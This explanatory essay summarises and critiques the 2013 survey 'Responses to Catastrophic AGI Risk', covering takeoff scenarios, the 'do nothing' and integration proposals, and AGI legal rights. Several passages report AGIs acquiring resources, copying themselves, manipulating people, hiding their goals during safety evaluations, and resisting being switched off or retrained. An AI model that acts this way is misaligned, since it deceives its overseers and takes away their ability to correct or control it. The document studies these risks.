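# The 2013 survey "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" and its verdicts on what society should do

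## What the survey is and how it was made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that would perform at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, including ones new to it. In July 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, issued "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey" as a technical report. MIRI had called itself the Singularity Institute until early that year. Kaj Sotala, a former MIRI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote the survey, which collects other people's proposals for dealing with the risk that such machines might cause harm on a global scale.

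"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" is a literature review, not a poll. Sotala and Yampolskiy read papers, books, blog posts and unpublished manuscripts, sorted the proposals they found, and added short assessments of their own. The proposals range from ignoring the risk to outlawing AGI.

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, the revised version for the journal *Physica Scripta*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) define a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill ten million people or more. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction. They contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which works only in particular domains such as chess, but admit that this sharp distinction is a simplification. By "safe AGI" they mean AGI that respects human values, meaning only the values that nearly everyone shares. A machine that destroyed humanity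 or forcibly reprogrammed people's brains would plainly fail to do so. If a proposal might change human values in a less obviously terrible way, they decline to judge whether the change would be good or bad.

The survey mentions that AGI could put people out of work and could give whoever owns it overwhelming military or political power. But it focuses mainly on machines that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even though their owners meant well.

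### From draft to journal article

The survey grew out of an eight-page paper by Yampolskiy on what he called AI safety engineering, in the conference volume *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence*. The next chapter in that volume, Yampolskiy's *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), is closer to the survey in form. It sorts proposals for dealing with superintelligent machines under headings such as prevention of development, restricted deployment, incorporation into society and self-monitoring. Each heading has a rough counterpart in the survey, but at least one proposal moved to a different category. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had suggested building a machine to watch the world and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. Yampolskiy listed this under prevention in 2012, but a later version, the "AGI Nanny", appears in the survey among designs for safe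 AGI.

In November 2012, after several months of work, Sotala posted *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* on LessWrong, an online forum where people debated AGI risk. The draft had a third author, Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute (SI). Sotala gave readers one week, until 23 November, to comment. He told them that the paper did not aim to be strongly argumentative but did comment on the proposals "from an SI-ish point of view". He wrote that none of the three authors had known all the proposals before they started, and that they had met nobody else who did. They hoped to publish in the sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of academic essays. Sotala later hid the draft, in case a future publisher disliked early versions being public, and incorporated the comments.

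By July 2013 Muehlhauser was no longer listed as an author. MIRI announced that it was publishing the report itself because it was too long for a journal, with 60 pages and more than 250 references. In a post on his own website, also titled *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala gave the length as 82 pages; MIRI's figure probably leaves out the reference list. He called the report the first comprehensive survey of the field and the paper he was proudest of, and said he had done the vast majority of the writing.

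The survey eventually appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The journal received the revised text on 15 April 2014, accepted it on 13 November and published it online on 19 December as an "invited comment", in a volume dated 2015. This version has 33 pages and 314 numbered references. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in the meantime, and the authors acknowledge in a footnote that it contains proposals they had no time to include.

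On 21 May 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) published *Corrigendum*, which replaced only parts of the reference list. The changes matter to anyone who follows the citations. For instance, the citation for a well-known line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, originally pointed to one of his blog posts and was corrected to point to the book chapter that contains the line. A chapter in a 2017 Springer book later reused the survey's text.

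### What the authors included, and from what standpoint

Sotala claimed that the survey covered every major kind of proposal, though not necessarily every example, and the authors had tried to find most of the examples too. The introduction to the journal version describes no search procedure, so the coverage depends on what the authors and their commenters knew or could find. They left out most work on machine ethics that deals with present-day systems, including most discussion of military robots. Otherwise they drew on a wide range of sources, including a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, a 1960 article in *Science* by Norbert Wiener, and posts on LessWrong. This was sensible because some of the literature was in blogs and self-published manuscripts. However, a proposal's inclusion in the survey doesn't mean that anyone had tested it, or even worked it out in detail.

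Sotala and Yampolskiy keep their own opinions separate from the summaries, in a passage headed "our view" at the end of each major group of proposals. The journal version has thirteen of these passages, five of them in the part on society, and a closing section picks out the proposals they find most promising. They call their analysis preliminary and write that they "do not have final answers". Their introduction drops the remark about an SI-ish point of view, but Sotala had worked at the institute, which also published the 2013 report. The verdicts are best read as judgements from inside the community that worried most about AGI, though the authors took some trouble to report the views of people who did not worry.

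### Two routes to catastrophe

One route is gradual. Employers replace workers with machines wherever machines do the job more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors. Sotala and Yampolskiy give examples that were already in use, such as software that finds relevant legal documents in place of lawyers and legal aides. Narrow AI often needs heavy modification, or a complete redesign, for each new task. As machines take over the easier tasks, work that demands flexibility makes up a growing share of the economy, and the reward for building a general system rises. Once AGIs exist, people leave more and more decisions to them, until the machines become very difficult to replace even if they have stopped being obedient. Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who blamed part of the high unemployment in the United States after 2008 on information technology.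 The argument doesn't depend on that claim, because the incentive to automate exists whatever the unemployment rate.

The other route is a sudden jump, in which AGIs become far more numerous or far more intelligent before society can adjust. This could happen through a *hardware overhang*, in which computers improve faster than AGI software, so that by the time somebody writes the software, enough cheap hardware exists to run thousands or millions of copies. It could happen through a *speed explosion*, in which AGIs design faster hardware, run on it, and then design the next generation in less time, until they reach physical limits. Or it could happen through an *intelligence explosion*, in which an AGI works out how to build a qualitatively more intelligent AGI, which then does the same. The three could also occur together and reinforce one another.

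The support for these mechanisms is uneven. The authors assess the overhang by comparing estimates of the brain's computing capacity with the machines of November 2012. Bostrom had put the brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second and the roboticist Hans Moravec at 10¹⁴, while the fastest supercomputer managed about 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second. That was a hundred times Moravec's estimate but only a tenth of Bostrom's. The authors warn that the two units do not convert reliably, so the comparison shows only that an overhang was possible. A speed explosion requires AGIs to automate much of hardware manufacturing, since otherwise the speed of human factories would limit it.

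The intelligence explosion is the most contested of the three. Yudkowsky argued that humans have never been able to deeply alter the processes that produce their intelligence, and that a mind able to edit itself directly might improve very quickly. The survey adds that this is possible only if powerful improvements of this kind exist to be found. J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI, replied that a single AGI would do better to specialise and trade than to spend its resources improving itself, though he thought a whole community of trading AGIs could still leave humanity behind. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that AGI might make the economy double in months instead of years. He doubted this would be a major risk, and compared it to the Industrial Revolution.

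Speed matters because it determines how much time people have to correct mistakes. In a *soft takeoff*, AGIs become far more powerful than humans, but slowly enough for people to keep responding. In a *hard takeoff*, an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Sotala and Yampolskiy took these terms from Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj, who had reserved "hard" for a rise of months or less, but lengthened the period because even a few years might be too short for society to react. In a third possibility, "capped intelligence", something prevents all AGIs from rising past a roughly human level.

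A slow start would not guarantee a slow finish. The authors illustrate this with research that people and machines share, using a relation like Amdahl's law from computing. Suppose that a share *h* of the work still needs people and that machines do the rest *k* times faster than people would. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*),

which approaches 1/*h* as the machines get faster. If half of the work still needs people, progress can at most double, which looks manageable. If only 1% does, progress can be a hundred times as fast. The authors write that going from 50% to 1% could make development "ninety-nine times faster". That figure fits a comparison with all-human research; measured from the half-automated stage, the gain is at most fiftyfold. The correction leaves their point intact, which is that most of the acceleration arrives near the end, after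 a long period that has given people little cause for alarm.

The survey's case that powerful AGIs would do harm does not depend on malice. Part of it comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and an agent cannot pursue its goal once it has been switched off. An AGI that pursued its goals efficiently would therefore tend to acquire resources, protect itself and copy itself onto other machines, without regard for anyone's safety unless its goals included it. Applying this conclusion to real AGIs requires assuming that they would closely resemble the rational agent of economic theory. The survey supports this assumption by arguing that agents who fall short of that ideal have weaknesses that others can exploit, and so have a reason to change themselves.

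The other part concerns the difficulty of writing good goals. Yampolskiy had used the order to "make all people happy", which a machine could carry out by lobotomising people, surgically fixing a smile on every face, or killing everyone, since no unhappy people would then remain. The survey's example is a machine that maximises the satisfaction of human preferences by altering people's brains so that they want things that are easy to supply. Getting most values right may not be enough either. Yudkowsky imagined an AGI that lacked only the value of novelty and filled the solar system with minds repeating one perfect experience for ever.

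### The scheme and the test

The survey sorts the proposals into three classes. Societal proposals concern what people and institutions should do. External constraints are limits placed on an AGI from outside, whatever it may want. Internal constraints build safety into the AGI's own goals or design. The societal class contains five options:

| Option | What the journal version puts under it |
| --- | --- |
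| Do nothing | AGI is too distant to deserve attention; the risk is small; humanity should accept being replaced |
| Integrate AGI into society | Legal and economic controls; fostering positive values |
| Regulate research | Review boards; encouraging research into safe AGI; differential technological progress (slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that reduce risk); international mass surveillance |
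| Enhance humans | Raising human abilities so that people keep pace with AGIs, perhaps by uploading (copying the information in a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there) |
| Relinquish the technology | Outlawing AGI; restricting hardware |

The authors write that the best course may involve several of these proposals at once.

Making some AGIs safe is not enough, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call a "frequently forgotten point." Every proposal must also provide a mechanism by which most AGIs, or perhaps nearly all, are either safe from the start or unable to do considerable harm. AGI software would be easy to copy, and more than one group might build it, so one laboratory's safe AGI would not by itself make the others safe. In a soft takeoff, several AGIs might compete, and those least burdened with goals such as respect for human values might win.

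This is a demanding standard for anything society might try. A code of conduct fails it if careless developers do not sign, and a national law fails it if the research moves abroad. The difference between "most" and "nearly all" also matters. In a soft takeoff, a large majority of safe AGIs, working with people, might hold a few unsafe ones in check. But in a hard takeoff, one unsafe AGI could be enough to lose everything, so "most" would be far too weak.

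The test also doesn't rule out relying entirely on a single machine. Yampolskiy had reported Yudkowsky's view that the first superintelligent system would be powerful enough to prevent any other from emerging. If Yudkowsky was right, one safe AGI that arrived first could meet the requirement by itself, and society would need to give its builders enough time. Otherwise, somebody would have to restrain every other developer for as long as AGI remained possible to build.

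## Doing nothing

Few of the people Sotala and Yampolskiy place under "do nothing" say outright that society should ignore AGI. Most make a claim that might imply inaction. Some say AGI is too far off to deserve attention, and others say it is not a great danger. Two say it would not matter if machines wiped out humanity.

### Too distant to matter

The computer engineers Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker had said that AGI was remote. Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors went further and called belief in AGI this century "fideistic", meaning that it belonged to religion, not science or engineering.

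Distance alone is a weak reason to ignore something. The more interesting argument is that attention to AGI takes attention away from other problems. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, called ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, objected to writers who begin a sentence with "if this technology were possible" and by the end of it treat the technology as something that is coming and needs a response now. He wrote mainly about human enhancement and nanotechnology, and mentioned machine intelligence only in passing, through a proposal to change criminal law so that courts could hold machines responsible. He also did not object to the sentence "if current warming continues, the Netherlands will be submerged", because it led people to ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could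 stop it. Asking how likely AGI is seems equally legitimate by that standard, so the 2007 paper gives less support for ignoring AGI than its place in the survey suggests.

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, attacked the idea of a technological singularity, usually defined as the moment when machines surpass human intelligence and begin to improve themselves. He denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, while he, born in 1956, had mainly seen the information age. He also criticised careless extrapolation from brain interfaces. People could use them to send a computer 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006, so enthusiasts expected them to be as fast as speech by 2020, ignoring the great concentration needed to send each bit. This is a good reason to distrust extrapolated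 trends, but it is not evidence that AGI is far away. The economic incentive to automate flexible work doesn't depend on technology as a whole speeding up.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint about attention. Dennett (2012), in *The Mystery of David Chalmers*, responded to a paper in which Chalmers, also a philosopher, took the singularity seriously. Dennett called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime" because it distracted people from their dependence on the internet. In the passage, which Goebel (2024), in *Dualism (5)*, quotes at length, Dennett asks who has a plan for running banks, hospitals and governments if the internet crashes. Like those who worried about AGI, he was concerned that society had failed to prepare for something that had not yet happened. The two sides differed mainly in how likely they thought their disasters were. Dennett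 (2015), in *The Singularity*, later compared the singularity to an urban legend, though one with "a certain scientific plausibility".

Two of the entries don't recommend inaction. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, was sceptical about AGI risk overall but thought more research would be valuable. The jurist Richard Posner thought dedicated efforts could wait, but that people should gather information in the meantime. Both views are close to the survey's own recommendations for this stage.

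### The asteroid comparison

Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that doing nothing could be reasonable if near-term AGI were extremely unlikely, if it were too early for any proposal to help, or if the proposals cost too much. They answer the argument that AGI is too distant to need attention by comparing it with asteroid impacts. Scientists generally agree that preventing impacts is worth studying, although nobody expects a civilisation-threatening one soon. According to estimates reviewed by the astronomer Bill Napier, many models predict one such impact every 500,000 years or more, though some do not rule out one every 100,000 years.

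If impacts happen at random, once every *T* years on average, the chance of at least one in the next century is

1 − e^(−100/*T*),

which is very close to 100/*T* when *T* is large. One impact per 100,000 years gives about 0.1%, and one per 500,000 years gives about 0.02%. The authors write that the probability of AGI within the same century "seems considerably higher", and that a hard takeoff might well follow.

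This comparison is uneven because an asteroid impact is itself the catastrophe, whereas the arrival of AGI is only a condition for one. The asteroid's 0.1% should be compared with the chance of AGI this century multiplied by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. For illustration, a 10% chance of AGI and a 1% chance of catastrophe after it would give 0.1%. Anyone who thinks AGI is less worrying than asteroids must therefore think at least one of these probabilities is quite low, and lower still if the true impact rate is one per 500,000 years.

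So the comparison shows that the subject deserves study, which is all the authors claim for it, but not what to do next. A risk of 0.1% may easily justify paying some people to investigate, but whether it justifies restricting an industry or banning a technology depends on what those measures would cost and whether they would work. Astronomers also have models for estimating how often impacts occur. Nobody had anything comparable for AGI, so the probability used in the multiplication was largely a matter of judgement.

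"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" gives a separate reason for starting early. Nobody knows which fields safe AGI will draw on or how much progress each must make. Value learning, in which an AGI would learn what people value, might by itself require AGI researchers, economists, mathematicians and philosophers, and some of their problems might need solving well before AGI exists. This partly answers the argument that later work will be more effective because it can be fitted to the machines people actually build. That argument holds for engineering, but probably less so for philosophical questions about what the machines should value.

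### Little risk

Other writers expected some form of AGI but were not alarmed. Joanna Bryson and Philip Kime thought its dangers would be no worse than those of other technologies. Blay Whitby observed that the most intelligent people have not consistently ended up with the most authority, and argued that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy find the point about motive intuitively appealing, but reply that almost any goal gives a machine reason to acquire resources and protect itself. They concede that the right design might partly work around such tendencies. But a system's mechanisms may interact in ways its designers don't foresee and give it goals nobody intended.

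"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" does not directly answer Whitby's historical observation. One possible reply is that people differ in intelligence within a fairly narrow range, and none can make a thousand copies of themselves. Bryson and Kime's claim is less reassuring than it sounds, since "other technologies" include nuclear weapons.

Others doubted that superintelligence was possible. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that there were no good examples of algorithms that people could improve indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the experiments needed to test theories. He added that people would become better able to cope with change as the pace of technology increased.

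"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" replies that AGIs would not have to be much more intelligent than humans to be dangerous. They could multiply by copying themselves, and similar AGIs might coordinate better than people do. Other things being equal, an AGI that thought twice as fast as a person would win at any intellectual task with a time limit, and the survey counts social skills among intellectual tasks. This reply doesn't refute McDermott or Deutsch on superintelligence, but it makes their arguments much less comforting. It does depend on hardware, because a human-level AGI that needed a whole supercomputer could not multiply quickly. Deutsch's claim about coping with change helps only if the people who have to cope are the ones who gain the new abilities.

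The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought it very unlikely that a stand-alone computer would become superintelligent, because the distributed intelligence of a society always outmatches an individual mind. In his view, superintelligence would come from improving the "global brain", the collective intelligence of everyone on Earth. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" asks why AGIs could not be distributed too. Many copies of one program, communicating perfectly, might be better understood as parts of a whole than as separate individuals, and they could take over much of the internet. They might then make up most of the global brain and do things that the humans in it opposed. Heylighen's argument concerns a single machine, so it does little to rule out the risk from a large population of machines.

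### "Let them kill us"

Under this heading, the survey discusses two writers who were untroubled by human extinction. The philosopher Eric Dietrich argued that people harm other species and have evolved to hurt one another, through child abuse, rape and racism among other things. He concluded that their disappearance would not matter as long as the machines that replaced them carried on only the good parts of humanity. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, he goes further and calls this the best thing that could happen to humans and to the rest of life on the planet. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, argued that the fate of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant because the galaxy alone has hundreds of billions of stars, and that it would be better if AGIs took over because they would be more intelligent than people in every way.

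Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this treats intelligence as if it were value. They cite Bostrom, who suggested that a civilisation of highly intelligent beings might not be conscious and might have no use for humour, love, games, friendship or art, which people enjoy because of dispositions that were once adaptive. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, including goals that people would consider worthless.

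That is a good answer to de Garis, whose argument from scale has another weakness. If one planet is too small to matter, it is hard to see why the machines on it would matter more, at least until they spread. The answer works less well against Dietrich, because he requires the machines to preserve what is good in humanity. But meeting that condition would take a great deal of work. Somebody would have to work out which parts of humanity are good and build machines that reliably carried them on, which is close to the problem that researchers on safe AGI were trying to solve. "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" also makes a value judgment of its own, that much about today's humans is worth preserving and that it should be possible to do so without the death of the people now alive.

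### The four propositions

After these replies, the authors argue that completely ignoring AGI risk would require a confident belief in at least one of four propositions:

1. AGI is very remote.
2. AGI poses no major risk even if somebody creates it.
3. Very little effective work is possible at this stage.
4. It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

They reject all four. Against the third, they point to research directions people could already pursue. They also cite Yudkowsky's suggestion that early work might show whole classes of AGI design to be unsafe, which developers should know before investing heavily in those designs.

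The most obvious omission from the list is cost, which "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" names as a possible reason for inaction when discussing the claim that AGI is too distant to matter. A person could reject all four propositions and still do nothing, because they think the available measures cost more than they are worth or that the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Nordmann and Dennett, two of the survey's own examples, argued roughly this about attention, so the list omits part of their case. It also leaves out the view that useful work is possible now but would achieve more later, and the view that intervention would backfire.

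Requiring confidence in one particular proposition also creates a problem. Suppose somebody gives each of the first three an even chance and treats them as independent. The probability that at least one is true is then 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This person is confident in none of the three, yet fairly confident that at least one of them makes action pointless. The remaining 12.5% is the chance that AGI is reasonably near, seriously dangerous and open to useful work now. That is far too high to ignore if the danger includes extinction, but this judgement depends on the size of the stakes and the resources needed to act. The four propositions leave out both those resources and probability.

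The gap hardly matters for cheap measures such as research, but it matters much more for regulation or a ban, where cost is a large part of the dispute.

### How confident can anyone be about dates?

"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" argues against the first proposition on the grounds that experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, which suggests that expertise doesn't help in making such predictions. If experts are unreliable, it argues, everyone else probably is too, so nobody should be highly certain that AGI is near or that it is not.

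The evidence comes largely from earlier work by Sotala. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. The dates were often fifty years apart. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) gave dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the 33 they counted as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They found no support for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives.

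They had theoretical reasons to expect poor results. Experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but someone predicting the first AGI gets no feedback for decades. People can often estimate how long hard work will take, but they are bad at predicting when an insight will come, and nobody knew how many insights AGI would require.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, later reported that this study's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column, and that both authors agreed. The 62 "expert" entries were apparently those labelled "expert authority", which described how the predictor had arrived at the date. The label covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups.

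Researchers then sorted the predictors by occupation. The percentages below are Armstrong's, published with Grace's correction. The median years cover only predictions made since 2000 and come from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the data with 65 predictions.

| Group | Predicted AI 10–25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead | Median year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
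| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The medians for futurists and for others are based on only six people each. The groups still look different, and some of the difference probably comes from who chooses to work on AGI or speak about it. AI Impacts also found that dates given in surveys were roughly a decade later than those in public statements by similar people. Such disagreement doesn't prove that expertise is useless.

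A narrower version of the survey's conclusion holds. When experts contradict one another, some of them may still be right for good reasons, but outsiders cannot easily tell which. Outsiders should therefore not be confident, though someone with a sound argument of their own could be. In 2013 nobody had produced a sound argument that AGI was very far off, and the dates AI researchers gave for its arrival did not support confidence in that claim either.

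## Integrating AI into society

People who propose integration accept that AGI may arrive within decades and may be dangerous. They want society to prepare laws, markets and shared values that would restrain AGIs, much as these already restrain people and companies. Robin Hanson made the most developed case for relying on law.

### Hanson's case for law

Hanson explained his view in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his law and economics students what sort of future robots they wanted, and most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones with no values of their own. Two dozen experts at a workshop shortly before the post were happier with capable robots, but most thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought they had overlooked the larger issue.

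Hanson begins with someone who has to leave their country and choose another. They would want a place that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and protected them from theft and violence, and would hardly choose by how its residents had answered the World Values Survey. Hanson applies the same reasoning to which immigrants a country should want, and then to robots. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, he argues, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell. Like someone choosing a country to retire in, they will mostly need the robots to respect their property. The economy would by then be so rich that even a modest income would buy people "a comfortable if not central place" in it.

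Hanson argues that robots' values matter less if robots get what they want mainly through trades that both sides agree to. A robot with strange desires is then no more threatening than a customer with strange tastes. He allows that people might reasonably worry about robots that could vote to overturn the law, or that were unhappy enough to revolt.

Hanson argues that even vastly more capable robots would still have a reason to respect people's property, because they will need law among themselves. If the same law protects robots from one another and people from robots, a robot that robs people weakens a rule it depends on.

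Hanson also doubted that the conflict was new, arguing in *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, that conflicts between more and less capable beings are common between generations. The survey uses retirement as an example, drawing on a summary by the economist James Miller. Young people could band together and take the wealth of old people who no longer produce anything, but they don't. AGIs might likewise let humans keep their wealth, and humanity could live well on a small fraction of the world's total.

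The analogy leaves out that young people expect to grow old and that many of them love their parents. An AGI will never become human, but it might expect to become obsolete when better AGIs arrive, which would give it some reason to defend owners who can no longer compete. This reason would be weak for an AGI that expected to keep upgrading itself.

One reader of the Overcoming Bias post replied that if people can build robots to value obeying the law, they can give them other good values. This objection is fair if obedience has to come from the robots' design, but it matters less if obedience comes from incentives, which is the more interesting version of Hanson's claim. But even obeying the law takes a good deal of understanding. Miller pointed out that legislators cannot foresee every case, so judges must interpret laws using common sense that nobody has managed to write down.

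### Reciprocity, taxes and good values

J. Storrs Hall wanted dealings between people and machines to be economic and to follow "universal rules of property and reciprocity", which is close to Hanson's position. Hans Moravec, who was less confident in markets, expected more efficient robots to squeeze people out of existence unless governments intervened. He thought taxes could support human populations for a long time, and he also wanted laws requiring every AGI to be programmed to be safe and subservient. The taxes probably depend on those laws, since a government would otherwise have to collect them from machines more capable than itself.

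Ray Kurzweil supported regulation, defensive research and giving up some dangerous technologies, but thought these might not be enough for AGI. He expected machine intelligence to be so closely integrated into society that it would reflect society's values, so he thought the best available protection was to foster good values. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that people should use technology to improve their own moral motives, because technology also increases their power to do harm.

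Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a mind's design limits which values it can absorb. Even people are not blank slates. Most cult members eventually leave, and dictatorships meet widespread resistance when they try to remake their citizens. According to one study they cite, therapy for psychopaths doesn't work and may make them better at manipulating others, though they also cite a more optimistic review. These examples show that growing up in a decent society is not enough to give every human good values, though not how hard it would be to teach such values to an AGI. An AGI might differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another.

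### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reason for optimism about trade with AGIs is *comparative advantage*. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because the gains depend on how much of one good each gives up to produce another.

Suppose a person needs three meals a day to live. They have little land, and can spend a day either growing one meal or maintaining ten computer servers. An AGI has a robot that is much better at both jobs.

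| | Servers maintained per day | Meals grown per day | Meals given up per server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Robot | 500 | 200 | 0.4 |
| Improved robot | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |

With the first robot, both sides gain if the AGI pays the person between 0.1 and 0.4 meals per server. At the top of that range, the person earns four meals a day for maintaining ten servers, which is enough to live on. Then the AGI improves the robot so that it maintains twice as many servers but grows no more food. The AGI will now pay at most 0.2 meals per server, because above that price it would do better to use the robot. The person starves on the resulting maximum of two meals a day, even though that is twice what they could grow alone.

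Comparative advantage guarantees that trade leaves people no worse off than working alone, but this doesn't protect those who could not survive by working alone. People are in danger when machines improve fastest at the jobs people still do, but progress doesn't always push wages down. If the robot had also become twice as good at growing food, the maximum wage would have gone back to four meals.

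The survey's historical example comes from the economic historian Gregory Clark. In 1901, Britain had 3.25 million working horses, which ploughed fields, pulled wagons and carriages over short distances and carried armies into battle. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had replaced many of them, there were fewer than two million. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which all of the horses could have kept their jobs, but that wage "did not pay for their feed", let alone for breeding new ones.

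Horses owned nothing, however, so they had no other income when their work lost its value. Hanson expects people to live off their property in the later era, and anyone with enough property can survive without a wage. Clark's horses are therefore good evidence against the hope that people will always be able to earn a living. They are weaker evidence against Hanson, except when it comes to people without property, who would need something like Moravec's taxes.

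### Replacement, manipulation and concealment

The argument from comparative advantage also assumes a fixed set of trading partners. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGIs might eliminate people and replace them with better partners. In the example above, the AGI might use the land and energy that support the person to run another robot, which would maintain 1,000 servers a day instead of ten. People already treat other species this way when they clear a forest to build homes. Since gains from trade do not rule this out, something else has to, such as a law that AGIs actually obey or the resources they would need to fight people who resist.

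AGIs could also ruin people without breaking property law, by selling them addictive substances or persuading them to make a long series of bad but voluntary trades that left them with almost nothing. Laws such as those against fraud offer some protection, but courts can apply them only if they can recognise the trick. AGIs with a deep understanding of psychology might also spread values that shifted power to themselves. The survey compares this with mass media, which idealise rare body types and so make people unhappy with their own bodies. This weakens Hanson's claim that people need not care much what their trading partners want, because a partner might change people's own values to suit its aims.

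An AGI with bad goals might also behave well while people were watching, and hide its goals better than any human could. In 2013 this was speculation, but there is now some evidence for it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models concealed their goals during safety evaluations and appeared well behaved only when tested. Concealment is a serious problem for any plan that starts AGIs with a trial period in society. Rewards and threats might keep such an AGI honest for a while, but they would stop working if it became much more powerful than the people using them.

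### The verdict and whether it follows

Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that it is better, for now, to work on building safe AGI than on integration. Some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, whatever society they grow up in, so integration needs strong enforcement. Even in a soft takeoff, AGIs eventually become too powerful for humans or narrow AI to police, so other AGIs must do the enforcing, which requires first knowing how to build AGIs that reliably share human values. Integration also needs a soft takeoff, because there would be no time for it if a small group of AGIs quickly took control of the world. A good design for safe AGI might work even in a hard takeoff.

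The need for a soft takeoff is a strong objection. Laws and customs take years to change, and a takeoff that starts slowly may speed up. In the survey's example of partly automated research, the fiftyfold limit on the late acceleration assumes that machines do their share of the work instantly. If they worked a hundred times faster than people, the gain would be

(0.5 + 0.5/100) / (0.01 + 0.99/100) ≈ 25.

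Courts and legislatures would find it very hard to keep up with even a twenty-five-fold acceleration. Hanson was less worried because he expected a broad economic transition in which many parties would grow rich together. Much of his disagreement with the survey is therefore about how AGI will arrive.

The claim that the enforcers must share human values is more doubtful, because on Hanson's account they only need to benefit from the law. If many AGIs own property and none can defeat all the others, each has a reason to punish theft, whatever it wants to do with its wealth. The survey does not answer this argument directly. The main weakness in Hanson's account is that AGIs might satisfy their shared interest in secure property with a law that protects AGIs but not people.

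The history of the Portuguese Inquisition supports both sides. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer, who describes how the Inquisition took all the assets of its victims, many of them wealthy merchants. People who had lent money to the imprisoned merchants could not recover it, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal. Robbing one group therefore damaged everyone's business, as Hanson's argument would predict. But the Inquisition did it anyway, and the king and nobility could do little to stop it.

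The survey's conclusion is reasonable advice about where to put scarce research effort, but it is a weak reason to neglect law altogether. By the survey's own standard, most or nearly all AGIs must be safe or unable to do great harm, and inventing a safe design doesn't make every developer use it. The survey also reports the more moderate position of the researcher Anders Sandberg, who thought that relying only on legal and economic controls would be a mistake, but that including them would make a strategy more robust.

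### Legal rights for AGIs

In recent legal scholarship, Salib and Goldstein have revived the property-rights argument and applied it to AGIs that do not share human goals. They propose that AGIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on AGIs being conscious. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights on economic grounds.

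Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from the company's, and a capable system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs they assign are only illustrative.

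| | AGIs attack | AGIs leave people alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AGIs 0 |
| People leave AGIs alone | People 0, AGIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A contract in which AGIs agreed not to attack people would not help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Threatening AGIs with punishment would add little if they already expected people to switch them off. A legal right not to be switched off would not be credible, because people would gain by withdrawing it later.

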